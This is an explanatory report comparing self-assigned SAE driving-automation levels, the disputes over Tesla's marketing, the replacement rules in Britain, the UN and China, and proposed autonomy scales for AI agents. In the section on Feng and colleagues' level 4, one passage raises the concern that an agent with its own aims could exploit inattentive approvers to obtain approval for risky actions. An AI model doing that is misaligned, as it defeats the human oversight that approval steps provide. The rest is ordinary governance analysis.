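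After a five-day hearing in July 2025, the administrative law judge ruled against Tesla, and the DMV adopted the findings on 16 December. Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling* quotes the judge as calling the name "Full Self-Driving" "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". The judge did not consider "Autopilot" plainly false, but said Tesla had used an ambiguous word to mislead buyers while keeping some deniability.

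The judge proposed suspending both of Tesla's licences for 30 days. The DMV permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturing licence and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with "Autopilot" before it would suspend the dealer licence. Tesla had already changed "Full Self-Driving" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It then dropped "Autopilot" from its marketing in California, and on 17 February 2026 the DMV announced that it would not suspend either licence (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). Tesla complied with the order without accepting the finding behind it. Four days before the announcement, it had sued to overturn that finding, arguing that the DMV never proved that the names had confused anyone. It had also complained that "not one single customer" came forward (quoted in O'Kane, *Tesla engaged in deceptive marketing for Autopilot and Full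 Self-Driving, judge rules*, 2025).

A lack of complaints is weak evidence, because a driver who has misunderstood a feature may not know it. A poll that Tesla commissioned for the case found that the names had at least partly confused roughly a third of buyers, according to Electrek. In an experiment from September 2020, researchers told some drivers that they were using "AutonoDrive" and others "DriveAssist". The "AutonoDrive" group spent 30% more time with their hands off the wheel, Fortune (2020) reported, and were much more likely to take more than five seconds to respond when the car told them to take control. The names were invented, so the experiment can't show how much harm "Autopilot" did, but it suggests that a name can change how people supervise a car.

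Federal regulators had also noticed that what Tesla told the public differed from what it told them. In a May 2024 email, attached to a later NHTSA letter, an official listed posts from Tesla's X account. One promoted the story of a man who let FSD drive him 13 miles to an emergency room during a heart attack, and another shared a video of a driver with his hands mostly off the wheel. Tesla's website still carried a video with the statement that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". The official asked Tesla to make its messages consistent with its user instructions, but acknowledged that the company could communicate with the public as it saw fit.

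European regulators had more leverage because Tesla needed their approval for FSD. *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla renamed the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe in October 2026, after Germany called the old name misleading. The American name stayed the same. That same month, a US federal appeals court ruled that California customers could not sue as a group over Tesla's claims about its self-driving hardware, because they could not show that all of them had seen the disputed statement. *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (Claims Journal, 2026) notes that the court did not decide whether the advertising was false.

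None of these disputes required Tesla to change its SAE level. A company can give regulators a defensible level and still mislead customers, because its advertisements don't have to include it.

### "Level 2+" and "Level 2++"

Level 2 is a broad category. It includes both a car that keeps its lane and distance on a motorway and a car that crosses a city through junctions and traffic lights, as long as a human is supervising. Companies that sell the more elaborate kind want customers to see the difference, so they have added plus signs to the number despite SAE's ban.

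Koopman initially dismissed "Level 2+", calling it a "totally made up marketing term" in 2022 and describing the competitive pressure on carmakers to add functions such as automatic merging and traffic-light detection. The term suits sellers because they can use the plus sign to advertise the extra functions, while the Level 2 label keeps the driver responsible and the feature outside rules that start at Level 3.

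Two years later, Koopman's *Time to Formally Define Level 2+ Vehicle Automation* (2024) proposed making the term official. A Level 2 feature would become Level 2+ once it can move from one road to another at an intersection or interchange. A car that only changes lanes on a motorway would stay at Level 2, while one that takes the exit ramp would be at Level 2+. Legislators would then regulate Level 2+ together with Level 3. Koopman gave up on the ban because people use the term with or without SAE's approval, so it may as well have a definite meaning.

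His larger reason is that people are bad at supervising automation that usually works. If a car stops at only half of all stop signs, its driver will be ready to brake at every one. But if a car has stopped correctly at 999 signs in a row, hardly anyone will be ready when it runs the thousandth. The feature that handles more of the journey may therefore need stricter rules than the simple one, even though the driver's official job is the same in both cars.

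SAE reasonably answers that the division of driving between human and system doesn't change when a car gains the ability to turn left. Adding a step for extra functions would mix two scales. SAE seems right about the vocabulary, but legislators use the levels to decide which cars need oversight, and a category that includes both cars is too coarse for that.

Under Koopman's definition, unlike SAE's, a regulator could also check the label without asking the manufacturer what it intended, because anyone can watch a car turn at a junction. Koopman concedes that someone would have to settle edge cases, such as what counts as a separate road. Companies might also design around the boundary, though a feature that does not leave the motorway would be much harder to sell as nearly self-driving.

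### The cost of claiming Level 3

A manufacturer that prefers a low label would most obviously avoid Level 3, where the driver may stop watching the road. Koopman argued in 2022 that Level 3 is safe only if the system takes full responsibility while it is engaged. He wrote that if a company ever blames the driver for a crash during that time, "it wasn't really Level 3".

Few companies have accepted those terms. In June 2024, Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot was the only Level 3 system available to American consumers on public roads, according to Electrek (2024). Almost every other carmaker's system, including Tesla's FSD, was at Level 2. In a December 2020 letter, Tesla kept City Streets below Level 3 by stating that responsibility would not shift to the system. It reserved the phrase "true autonomous features" for Level 3 and above, and promised not to release such features without any required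 permits.

The shortage of Level 3 cars doesn't prove that carmakers are dodging liability. Koopman himself describes the technical gap between Levels 2 and 3 as "night and day" in all but the easiest conditions, and a company that can't close it ought to stay at Level 2. The worry is that a company that comes close can keep improving a Level 2 feature until drivers stop paying attention, while leaving them officially responsible. Moving to Level 3 would make the company responsible and require permits and extra crash reports, even though the car might behave much the same on most days.

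### Wording, self-assignment and missing checks

Some of these problems came from wording that a committee or legislature could fix. Uber exploited a state definition that did not clearly cover unfinished systems. SAE later added its statement about test drivers, but Smith noticed in 2021 that California's regulations still cited an older edition without it. "Level 2+" is also largely a wording problem, since SAE offers no approved way to distinguish a lane-keeping system from one that drives across town.

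Clearer wording would not have settled the argument over City Streets. The manufacturer knows its own design intent best, but it also has a financial interest in which level it assigns. Tesla's label may well have been correct, but because Tesla assigned it, nobody outside the company could confirm it, and the company's public statements gave outsiders good reason to doubt it.

An outside check could have reduced that doubt, and California had a partial one. The DMV asked sensible questions, but the call in March 2021 lasted half an hour, and the letter that followed relied on Tesla's own classification. A stronger check would have covered the design documents and the instructions to testers, and set a deadline for the DMV to accept or reject the classification.

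The misleading names were mainly an enforcement failure, because J3016 gives SAE no power over advertising. California's decision on "Autopilot" came eleven years after Tesla began using the name. The state had stopped Uber within a week, but in that case it had already decided that the 16 cars needed a permit, and it could revoke their registrations.

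## What have governments put in place of self-assigned driving levels?

Since 2024, Britain, China and a United Nations forum have written rules for automated cars that no longer rely on the level a manufacturer assigns. Britain left levels out of its law, and the UN forum apparently did the same. China kept levels but attached mandatory safety requirements to them. Many of these rules take effect only in 2027, so much less is known about their results than about their design.

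### Koopman's operating modes

One alternative came from a critic, Koopman (2021), whose *A Driver-Centric User's Guide to Vehicle Automation Modes* proposed four modes for talking to consumers and legislators and left the SAE levels to engineers. The modes depend on what the person in the driver's seat still has to do, including tasks outside J3016 such as buckling in the children and dealing with the aftermath of a crash.

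| Mode | Who drives | Who keeps the driving safe | Who handles other safety tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Human, with help | Human | Human |
| Supervised | Vehicle | Human | Human |
| Automated | Vehicle | Vehicle | Human |
| Autonomous | Vehicle | Vehicle | Vehicle |

The driver's liability depends on which mode in the table is in use. In Supervised mode, the driver is liable for a crash unless the car did something that no reasonable driver could have caught in time. In Automated mode, the driver may read a book and is not responsible for driving errors, but is still responsible for making sure children wear seat belts.

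Koopman adds a category for road testing, in which a trained safety driver supervises immature technology and the testing organisation is responsible for safety. He thinks ordinary drivers can't safely supervise a car that turns at intersections, so he would usually treat such a car as a test vehicle. On that view, Tesla's customers were doing road testing, regardless of what the company intended to release.

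The modes don't exactly match SAE's levels. Koopman puts Level 3 under Supervised because he reads J3016 as requiring the driver to step in even without a warning. That is a harsh reading, since J3016 limits this duty to obvious breakdowns. His proposal changes only the first of the four powers, writing the scale. A carmaker could still pick its own mode, but it would find it harder to hide what it expects of the driver.

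### Britain's self-driving test

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* also starts from the person's duties, but it lets the state decide whether a car counts as self-driving. A car passes the Act's "self-driving test" if its maker intends a feature to let it travel autonomously and the car can do so safely and legally. "Autonomously" means that equipment controls the car and nobody is watching the car or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. "Safely" means to an "acceptably safe standard", and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of a traffic infraction.

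The first half of the test resembles SAE's design intent. The second half is about performance, which SAE left out of its levels as too hard to verify. Britain instead relies on the judgement of the Secretary of State, the minister responsible, about whether the car passes in particular places and conditions.

If the maker of the traffic-jam feature applies for authorisation and the minister agrees, the authorisation specifies the feature, how to engage it and where it may operate, perhaps on motorways in slow traffic. It also gives the feature one of two modes: "user-in-charge", where someone in the car must be in a position to take control, or "no-user-in-charge", where nobody has to be but a licensed operator must oversee the journey.

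Each authorised car also needs an "authorised self-driving entity", which must make sure the car keeps passing the test. The user-in-charge commits no offence through the way the car drives itself, for example if it runs a red light. The user-in-charge is still responsible for being drunk, for unpaid tolls and for leaving the car parked illegally.

When the jam clears, the car issues a "transition demand", which works like SAE's request to intervene. The person's immunity ends when the time allowed for taking over runs out. If nobody responds, the car must still handle the situation safely, and if it doesn't, the person keeps their immunity for the consequences.

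The minister can suspend or withdraw an authorisation without the company's consent, even for a single traffic infraction by the car. Under J3016, a feature keeps its level even if it drives badly.

The state now holds all four powers, but the manufacturer still decides whether to apply. It could sell the same car as driver assistance by telling the driver to watch the road, which is roughly what Uber and Tesla argued in California. The Act makes this less attractive because the driver then has no immunity and the company can't market the car as self-driving.

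Under the marketing rules, the minister may reserve particular words or symbols for authorised vehicles. A business also commits an offence if its advertising is likely to confuse drivers about whether an unauthorised car can safely and legally drive itself. The maximum penalty is two years in prison, and directors can be personally liable. A court must assume that an unauthorised car cannot drive itself, so a company can't defend its slogan by arguing that the software is good enough. It can argue that it took all reasonable precautions against confusion, as a company with prominent warnings presumably would.

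As of December 2026, the self-driving test has not yet been used. The minister may not authorise any car until both Houses of Parliament have approved a statement of safety principles. The UK government opened a consultation on a draft on 17 June (*Automated vehicles*, 2026). According to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, the draft contains ten principles and the consultation's closing date was 9 September. CMS expects authorisations to become possible in the second half of 2027.

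The Act's rules on permits for automated passenger services came into force on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026). These permits can cover trials of taxi-like and bus-like services, so companies may carry passengers before the main scheme opens.

### The UN regulations of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body where governments agree technical rules for vehicles, adopted two texts on automated driving systems. One is a global technical regulation, which countries write into their own law. The other, UN Regulation No. 185, lets one country approve a vehicle type and others recognise the approval. China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026) reports that China, the European Union, the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and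 Japan jointly led work on the global technical regulation.

According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a manufacturer must run an audited safety management system, show that its simulations and other test tools are credible, and demonstrate that the automation poses no unreasonable risk. The driving system must drive at least as well as a competent human. After the sale, the manufacturer must monitor and report how its cars perform, and each car must record safety data.

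The evidence goes into a "safety case", which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough to put on the market. There is no single pass mark, such as a maximum number of crashes per million miles. For the traffic-jam feature, a manufacturer might combine simulated jams, staged crash scenes on a test track and records from real motorways.

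The UN regulation on automated driving systems seems to have dropped SAE's level numbers. *The UN GTR for ADS*, an account by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, mentions them only when it describes the regulation's history, which includes a 2019 framework covering Level 3 and above. The regulation instead distinguishes features that need a fallback user from features that don't. It is still clearly influenced by SAE, because it defines an automated driving system as one that can perform the entire dynamic driving task. A system that needs constant supervision therefore falls outside the rules, just as it falls below Level 3.

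Countries differ in who checks the safety case. Under Regulation No. 185, a national approval authority checks it. Under the global technical regulation, a country can choose government approval or let manufacturers certify their own vehicles, as the United States does for cars in general. A self-certifying manufacturer would still have to meet government-written requirements, but could sell the car without outside approval. NHTSA invited public comment on the draft to help form the US position and consider how the draft might relate to future domestic rules, so American carmakers have no new duties yet.

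Governments now write the requirements, though industry took part. China's industry ministry organised companies to submit technical proposals. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the proposal and its meeting records, reports that the carmakers' association OICA welcomed the drafts. The manufacturer still decides whether to build a feature that needs a fallback user, but it has to justify that design with evidence.

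The FIA, the international motoring federation, called the rules the beginning of a framework in its statement *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), and warned against treating them as definitive validation of the technology. In November 2026, seven parties, including China, the European Union and the United States, proposed a second phase of work, with final draft amendments due by January 2029.

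### China's levels and mandatory rules

China's classification, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Taxonomy of Driving Automation for Vehicles* (2021), has six levels like SAE's and took effect in March 2022. It was still in use in November 2026, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide compiled with the help of AI. An older article reposted in Sina's *自动驾驶国内新标准即将实施,对比国外标准有何不同?* (2026) reports that the industry ministry proposed the classification and that 11 carmakers and suppliers helped draft it. Much as in the United States, the companies that would use the scale helped write it, but in China they did so under a government ministry.

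The classification departs from J3016 in several ways.

- Level 0 is "emergency assistance" instead of "no driving automation". A Level 0 system must detect and respond to some objects and events, as automatic emergency braking does. Plain cruise control can't, so it falls outside the scale.
- Level 2 is "combined driver assistance" instead of "partial driving automation", which makes it harder to present a Level 2 car as nearly self-driving.
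- Each level has requirements marked "shall". A Level 1 system must release control as soon as the driver requests it. A Level 4 system must detect its own failures and bring the car to a minimal risk condition if the user doesn't respond.

The third difference matters most for self-assignment because an inspector could test whether a Chinese Level 1 system gives up control when the driver asks, whereas SAE's levels describe what the maker intends. But the Chinese classification is only a recommended standard, and Sina's article quotes industry figures who doubted it would change how companies described their products.

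The government later intervened in advertising directly. In April 2025, the industry ministry told carmakers to stop using terms such as "autonomous driving" in advertisements for driver assistance. In August 2026, four agencies began a year-long enforcement campaign that includes checking whether marketing matches what a car can do. The following month, the Supreme People's Court issued guidance on remedies for cases where a company misrepresents a car's level of automation. These measures address the kind of mismatch between marketing and capability that California took years to resolve in Tesla's case.

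The larger change is a pair of mandatory safety standards. The standard for Levels 3 and 4, which regulators approved in July 2026 and the ministry announced in August, takes effect on 1 July 2027. China Daily's *Safety rules for self-driving cars unveiled* (2026) reports that these systems must be as safe as a qualified and attentive human driver. A Level 3 car must monitor whether the driver can take over, and must carry out a minimum-risk manoeuvre if the driver doesn't respond. Manufacturers must also run simulation, track and road tests, according to China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026). Inspectors then review the company's safety file and run their own tests to confirm its claims.

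The other standard covers Level 2 and takes effect six months earlier, on 1 January 2027 (Li, 2026, *National Standard for Combined Driver Assistance Systems Released*). It largely closes the Level 2 loophole, because a Chinese carmaker that avoids the Level 3 rules by labelling its system Level 2 now comes under another mandatory standard. The rule will affect many cars, since 70.5% of new passenger cars sold in China in the first half of 2026 had Level 2 systems.

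China's government therefore now controls most of the checking and the consequences, since companies may not make, sell or import products that fail a mandatory standard. Manufacturers still choose which level to build for. A draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law would go further by requiring a qualified institution to test whether an automated car obeys traffic rules before it could enter the market. The draft would also make the manufacturer responsible for violations while the automation was active, unless it could prove that the automation had nothing to do with them.

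Another draft standard would reserve blue-green lamps for cars at Level 3 or above. The lamps would switch on and off with the automation, and the driver couldn't operate them by hand. Police and other road users could then see whether the car was supposed to be driving itself, which they can't learn from an SAE level in an owner's manual.

### Delay, divergence and small firms

These schemes have been slow to arrive. The UN texts took about ten years. Britain's authorisation scheme will open more than three years after Parliament passed the Act, if the current timetable holds. A 2018 British law also let the minister list vehicles as automated, but the list was still empty in June 2026 (Allchorne, Folan and McCabe, 2026). SAE needed far less time to publish its levels, partly because it didn't have to decide whether any particular car was safe.

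Some of the delay did little harm, because the driverless cars that people expected a decade ago mostly failed to appear. The greater harm is that regulators spent those years on self-driving cars while carmakers sold millions of cars that drivers must supervise. Britain and the UN forum still do much less than China to regulate these supervised cars. The UN regulations exclude supervised systems, and the British Act deals with them mainly through its marketing offences.

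Divergence between national rules is harder to judge. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that manufacturers feared a car built for one market could be blocked from others. Mutual recognition under Regulation No. 185 should help, but China has told the UN forum that its national rules add more detailed provisions. Britain's safety benchmark is a "careful and competent" driver, the UN's is a "competent" driver and China's is a "qualified and attentive" driver. These may turn out to mean the same thing, but without a numerical pass mark, each authority will have to decide for itself, and one could reject a safety case that another accepted.

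A small company will probably find it harder than a large one to prove that its system is safe. It has to pay for audits, simulations and test driving before it can sell anything. In Pingshan, a district of Shenzhen, a company that wants to run a paid pilot generally needs 30,000 km of earlier demonstration or pilot driving in China, or 10,000 km of automated driving in the district. To test on motorways, it needs at least 10 million yuan of liability cover per vehicle. In Britain, an authorised self-driving entity must have "good financial standing". These requirements could favour established firms, though they don't show how many smaller ones have given up.

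Some of this burden is reasonable. The manufacturer has the design documents and test results, so it can prove its case much more easily than a regulator can disprove it. Financial requirements also protect people the car injures. The British minister can authorise a single vehicle for limited locations, so a small company need not prove that its car can drive everywhere. This might suit a firm with one shuttle on one route.

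Regulators who approve vehicles also depend on evidence that the manufacturer prepares. A company that overstated its system's level to customers could overstate the system's safety to an inspector. China's confirmation tests are one safeguard. Britain's Act lets officials demand information and, with a warrant, search premises. It also makes it an offence to withhold safety information or give false information about safety.

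## Which autonomy scales have been proposed for AI agents?

While governments were moving away from self-assigned levels for cars, people at universities, AI companies, a think tank and an oil company were writing new levels for AI agents. At least a dozen scales now exist, and many cite J3016 as a model. The scales classify agents by different criteria, including what the user does, what the software controls, how skilled the system is and who should pay for damage. None of the best-known scales came from a standards body, although standards bodies have begun their own projects.

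### The user's role

Feng and colleagues at the University of Washington proposed a scale that sorts agents by the role left to the user. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, published it in 2025. The scale is mainly meant to help developers choose how much autonomy to build into an agent.

| Level and user's role | What the agent does | What the user can do | Example from June 2025 |
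|---|---|---|---|
| 1, operator | Helps on request while the user plans | Decide on every action | Microsoft Copilot |
| 2, collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Edit the agent's work or take it over | OpenAI's Operator |
| 3, consultant | Plans and does most of the work, and asks for advice | Give feedback and request changes | Gemini Deep Research |
| 4, approver | Works alone until it gets stuck or reaches a consequential action | Approve or refuse, and set when the agent must ask | Devin, a coding agent |
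| 5, observer | Makes every decision itself | Read the logs and press an emergency off switch | The AI Scientist, a research agent |

Each level gives the user different controls, so an outsider can often tell the levels apart by using the product. At level 2 the user can rewrite the agent's draft, but at level 3 may only be able to comment on it. This is an advantage over J3016, where the level can depend on what the manufacturer intends.

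Feng and colleagues name their autonomy levels after the user's role, and the names can be confusing. OpenAI's Operator is a level 2 product, so its user is a "collaborator" rather than an "operator". A user who must approve every action is at level 1 and so is not called an "approver".

Level 4 is the hardest to define. The agent must stop before "consequential" actions, but Feng and colleagues accept that it may not reliably recognise them. They also worry that users will approve requests without reading them, and that an agent with aims of its own could exploit this to get approval for something risky. If the user is inattentive, a level 4 agent is in practice close to level 5.

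The "user" can be another AI agent, because Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request. Suppose one agent asks a second agent to repair the online shop's checkout page and approves its releases. The second agent is at level 4, even though no human has approved anything. A buyer who reads "user as approver" on a label would probably assume that the approver is a person.

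### Four scores in place of one

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Carnegie Mellon University and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind score each agent separately on four properties. Together, the scores make up the agent's "agentic profile", which is meant to help governments and companies match oversight to the agent. Nature published a later version in August 2026 as "Agentic profiles for effective AI governance". Its abstract, which The Living Library reproduced, keeps the same four properties.

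Each score runs from 0 to 5.

- *Autonomy* is how far the agent can act without outside direction. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted this score from the SAE levels. At 2 the person in charge must be ready to take control at any time, and at 4 the agent can do everything alone in certain circumstances.
- *Efficacy* is how much the agent can change its surroundings.
- *Goal complexity* starts with a single goal that the agent pursues directly. At 4 the agent balances many subgoals, and at 5 it can also generate goals of its own.
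- *Generality* is the range of tasks, from a single game to everything a human mind can do.

The efficacy score combines the size of an agent's effects with where they occur. An agent with a slight influence on the physical world scores 3, as does one with complete control of a simulation.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score four systems to show what a single scale would miss. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model with access to software tools, both score 3 for autonomy. AlphaGo scores 1 for both efficacy and generality because it can only play Go, while Claude scores 3 for both because it can operate a computer and work in many fields. A regulator who knew only the autonomy scores would treat the two systems alike.

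The scores involve a good deal of judgement, and another assessor could defend a different profile for AlphaGo. It chooses all its moves without human help but gets only 3 for autonomy, partly because people start the games and deal with technical problems. It gets 1 for efficacy, although Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe its mastery of the game as complete, and complete control of a simulated environment would normally earn a 3.

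### Who pays for the damage

In *Levels of Autonomy* (2024), Soder, Smakman and colleagues proposed a scale for deciding who is liable when an agent causes harm. Interface, a European think tank, published an expanded version, *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), with the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute. The expanded version is mainly about tort law, which lets injured people seek compensation from someone they have no contract with.

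Interface's scale has five levels, based on how broad the agent's tasks are, who decides when and how it acts, and how freely it can access outside tools and websites. As the user loses control, liability moves towards the "developer", which includes both the company that built the underlying model and the companies that built software around it. Interface groups them because an injured person can rarely tell which of them made the mistake.

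The document is inconsistent about where responsibility starts to shift away from users. According to its summary, users remain largely liable at levels 1 and 2, and the shift starts at level 3. In the main text, users are still "in charge" at level 3, and the shift starts at level 4. A court applying the scale to a level 3 agent would have to choose between the two versions.

The levels also matter for strict liability, under which someone must pay for harm even if they took every reasonable precaution. Interface thinks level 5 agents may be risky enough to justify strict liability, while agents at levels 1 to 3 probably aren't. For level 4 agents, it depends on built-in checks, such as requiring a user to approve transactions. Interface also warns against shielding users from all liability, because a customer could then deploy a very autonomous agent carelessly and leave its developer to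 pay for any harm.

Interface hopes these rules will encourage developers to build better controls. They might, but developers could also add a token approval button that keeps the user liable, much as in the Level 2 loophole.

Interface cites Britain's vehicle laws as a precedent and describes them as a classification by levels of autonomy, but the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 relies on a minister's authorisation and has no numbered levels. Interface concedes that AI agents have no comparable authorisation scheme, so its scale adopts the British transfer of liability without the official check that Britain requires first.

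### What an agent can do and what it may do

In their July 2026 proposal, Zheng and colleagues at ExxonMobil use two five-level scales, one for capability and one for the autonomy the company allows. They wrote the scales for ExxonMobil's own reviews of AI projects, where lawyers and risk managers work alongside engineers.

The capability levels resemble jobs: C1 is a tool, C2 an adviser, C3 a junior operator, C4 a senior operator and C5 a plant manager. Zheng and colleagues put some coding tools at C3 and the most advanced coding agents at C4. The allowed levels have short names that describe what the human still does.

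- A1, "hands on": the human does the work and calls the agent for small tasks.
- A2, "instructions on": the agent gives advice, and the human acts on it.
- A3, "eyes on": the agent acts under human supervision.
- A4, "mind on": the human sets goals and limits but does not supervise each step.
- A5, "mind off": the human sets policies, and the agent runs the operation within them.

Reviewers first rate the agent's capability, which caps the autonomy they can allow. An agent with capability C4 can have autonomy level A4 at most. Reviewers then ask whether the risk at that level is acceptable, given the possible damage and whether anyone could undo it. If the risk is too high, they consider a lower level, and if even A1 is too risky, the agent needs a redesign.

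Rating capability and autonomy on separate scales lets a company change an agent's autonomy level without assessing its capability again. ExxonMobil runs its drilling-data agent at C4 and A3, but could move it to A2, where it would only recommend repairs, without changing its capability rating. Reviewers must also rate the system as a whole. The drilling-data agent consists of several smaller agents that are each rated C3, but the system is rated C4 because together they can pursue a larger goal.

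The question about risk is the method's weak point for anyone outside ExxonMobil. The company answers it with its own questionnaires and advisers, and Zheng and colleagues suggest that other organisations use whatever process they have. Two companies could therefore follow the method correctly and still allow the same agent different levels. The order of the lowest levels is also odd, because an A1 agent can carry out small tasks while an A2 agent only gives advice.

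### Scales from AI and cloud companies

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote *Levels of AGI* to track progress towards artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what human minds can do. Their main scale compares systems with skilled adults. According to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's summary, a level 2 system matches the median skilled adult on most tasks, a level 3 system reaches the 90th percentile, and a level 5 system outperforms every human. A separate scale grades autonomy by the AI's role, from tool at level 1 through consultant, collaborator and expert to agent at level 5.

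*Defining AI-Native Systems* (2026) describes a five-step scale from Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The scale sorts agents by how much of a program's flow the model controls. At the lowest step, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second step the model chooses between branches, at the third it selects tools, and at the fourth it decides whether to continue. At the top step, it writes and runs new code. The scale supports an argument that nobody should build fully autonomous agents.

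Bloomberg made OpenAI's five stages public in July 2024. The stages are chatbots, "reasoners", agents, "innovators" and AI that can do the work of a whole organisation. OpenAI used them to describe its own progress, so they don't cover approvals or permissions.

Cloud companies mostly want to help customers secure their agents, and Amazon Web Services published four "scopes" to do this in November 2025. In scope 2 a human must approve every change, in scope 3 a human starts the job and the agent finishes it alone, and in scope 4 the agent can start jobs by itself. The scopes usefully distinguish who starts the work, which most of the other scales leave out. Some industry scales copy the six levels of driving automation. For example, a chart in Conffab's *The 5 levels of AI agent autonomy* (2025) sets them beside six levels for software-development agents.

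### The shop's agent on four scales

None of the scales' creators has rated the online shop's coding agent, but their definitions suggest the following levels for its full-approval set-up and its deployment-approval set-up, in which the developer approves only the release.

| Scale | Range | Full approval | Deployment approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | 1–5 | 1 | 4 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, autonomy score | 0–5 | 2 | 3 |
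| Interface | 1–5 | 2 or 3 | 3 or 4 |
| Zheng and colleagues, allowed autonomy | 1–5 | 3 | 3 |

When the shop stops requiring approval for edits and tests, the agent moves up three levels on Feng and colleagues' scale but stays at A3 on ExxonMobil's, because A3 covers both actions that a human approves and unapproved actions that someone can reverse. ExxonMobil's levels depend mostly on whether a mistake can do lasting harm, while Feng and colleagues' depend on how often the agent involves the user.

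Several of these placements are open to dispute. The user does the planning at Feng and colleagues' level 1, but the shop's agent works out its own repair, so a strict reader might move it to level 2. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define autonomy by what the system "can" do, so the approvals might not affect the agent's level. On Interface's scale, it is unclear whether the agent belongs at level 3 or 4, which could affect who pays if it breaks the checkout page. The shop is still in charge at level 3, but some of the liability may pass to the agent's developer at level 4.

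Read literally, the Hugging Face scale puts the agent at the top level in both set-ups, because the agent writes and runs code. Approval prompts don't change which parts of the program the model controls.

Published ratings of real products also disagree. In April 2025, Interface cited Devin and the AI Scientist as early agents with "some, albeit limited" autonomy. Feng and colleagues, using information public as of June 2025, rated Devin at level 4 and the AI Scientist at level 5, the top of their scale.

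### What "level 3" means

Specialised fields also have their own autonomy scales. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) has three levels for medical agents, and *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) has five, numbered 0 to 4, for companies' information systems. The same level number can therefore mean very different things on different scales.

| Scale | Meaning of level 3 |
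|---|---|
| SAE J3016 | The car drives itself, and a human must take over on request |
| Feng and colleagues | The agent leads the work and consults the user |
| Zheng and colleagues, allowed autonomy | The agent acts under human supervision |
| Morris and colleagues, autonomy | The AI is a collaborator |
| OpenAI | The AI can take actions, as any agent can |
| *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* | The highest level, which no medical agent has fully reached |
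| *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* | The system takes low- and moderate-risk actions without continuous supervision |

If a hospital copied the limit "no higher than level 3" from another industry's contract and applied it to the medical scale, it would allow every existing medical agent.

Level names, like level numbers, mean different things on different scales. Lassiter and Bent compare several of the scales, two of which use "consultant". It refers to the AI at level 2 of Morris and colleagues' scale, but to the user at level 3 of Feng and colleagues' scale. "Agent" is the top level of Morris and colleagues' autonomy scale and the middle level of OpenAI's, while every level of Feng and colleagues' scale describes an agent.

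### Where the driving analogy fails

J3016 divides a single task, driving, between a human and a machine. Driving has known parts, such as steering, braking and watching the road, and each can be assigned to one or the other. AI agents repair web pages, buy train tickets and read oil-field reports, and these tasks have no common list of parts. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define full autonomy as the ability to perform "all tasks" without oversight, so the reader has to decide which tasks that includes.

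Driving also has a familiar human baseline. SAE defines Level 5 by where a typical human driver could drive, and regulators in Britain and China could base their safety standards on a competent driver because people broadly know what one is. The right baseline for the shop's agent is less clear. It could be a junior developer, a payments specialist or a team that reviews its own work, and each would catch different mistakes.

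The operational design domain, meaning the conditions a driving feature is designed for, is also hard to apply to agents. A carmaker can restrict a feature to slow motorway traffic, but an agent with a browser and a command line can reach almost anything on the internet. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* offers substitutes while warning that the transfer "is not mechanical". It replaces the driving domain with the range within which a company's policy applies, and the safe stop with a return to an earlier stable state. Returning to an earlier state works for code with a version history, but works badly for a payment or an email, which nobody can simply roll back.

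Users can change an agent's permissions quickly, and for labels this is the most important difference between agents and cars. A driver can't turn a Level 2 feature into a Level 4 one from a menu, but a developer who is tired of approval prompts can often click "always allow" and change the agent's level in seconds. J3016 avoids much of this problem because supervision doesn't affect the level, whereas Feng and colleagues define levels largely by the user's involvement. A scale for agents can ignore what users change, as SAE's does, or it can describe what users actually do, in which case a label can go out of date whenever someone changes a permission.

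Changes by the vendor raise a similar problem. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that new tools, memory or reasoning can alter an agent's profile even if the underlying model doesn't change. They ask when a changed agent should count as a different one, and suggest reassessing each deployment regularly. That would be an enormous job for a vendor with thousands of customers, unless the customers did most of it.

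A ranked scale can also make the highest level look like the goal. Technology and Society criticises the SAE levels for directing innovation toward one end point, whether or not it is desirable. J3016 states that a higher level isn't better, but Conffab describes the levels as milestones for carmakers. Full autonomy may be a bad goal for AI agents. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider it undesirable unless the system is aligned with human aims and has tight limits on its abilities and effects, and Mitchell and colleagues oppose building fully autonomous agents.

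### Why a rough vocabulary still helps

A common scale can still be useful despite these failures. *Data Agents* (2026), which describes levels from 0 to 5 for agents that manage and analyse data, argues that without a shared vocabulary people use one word for very different systems. The car industry had the same problem before J3016. Despite its criticism, Technology and Society calls the SAE levels a "much-needed language".

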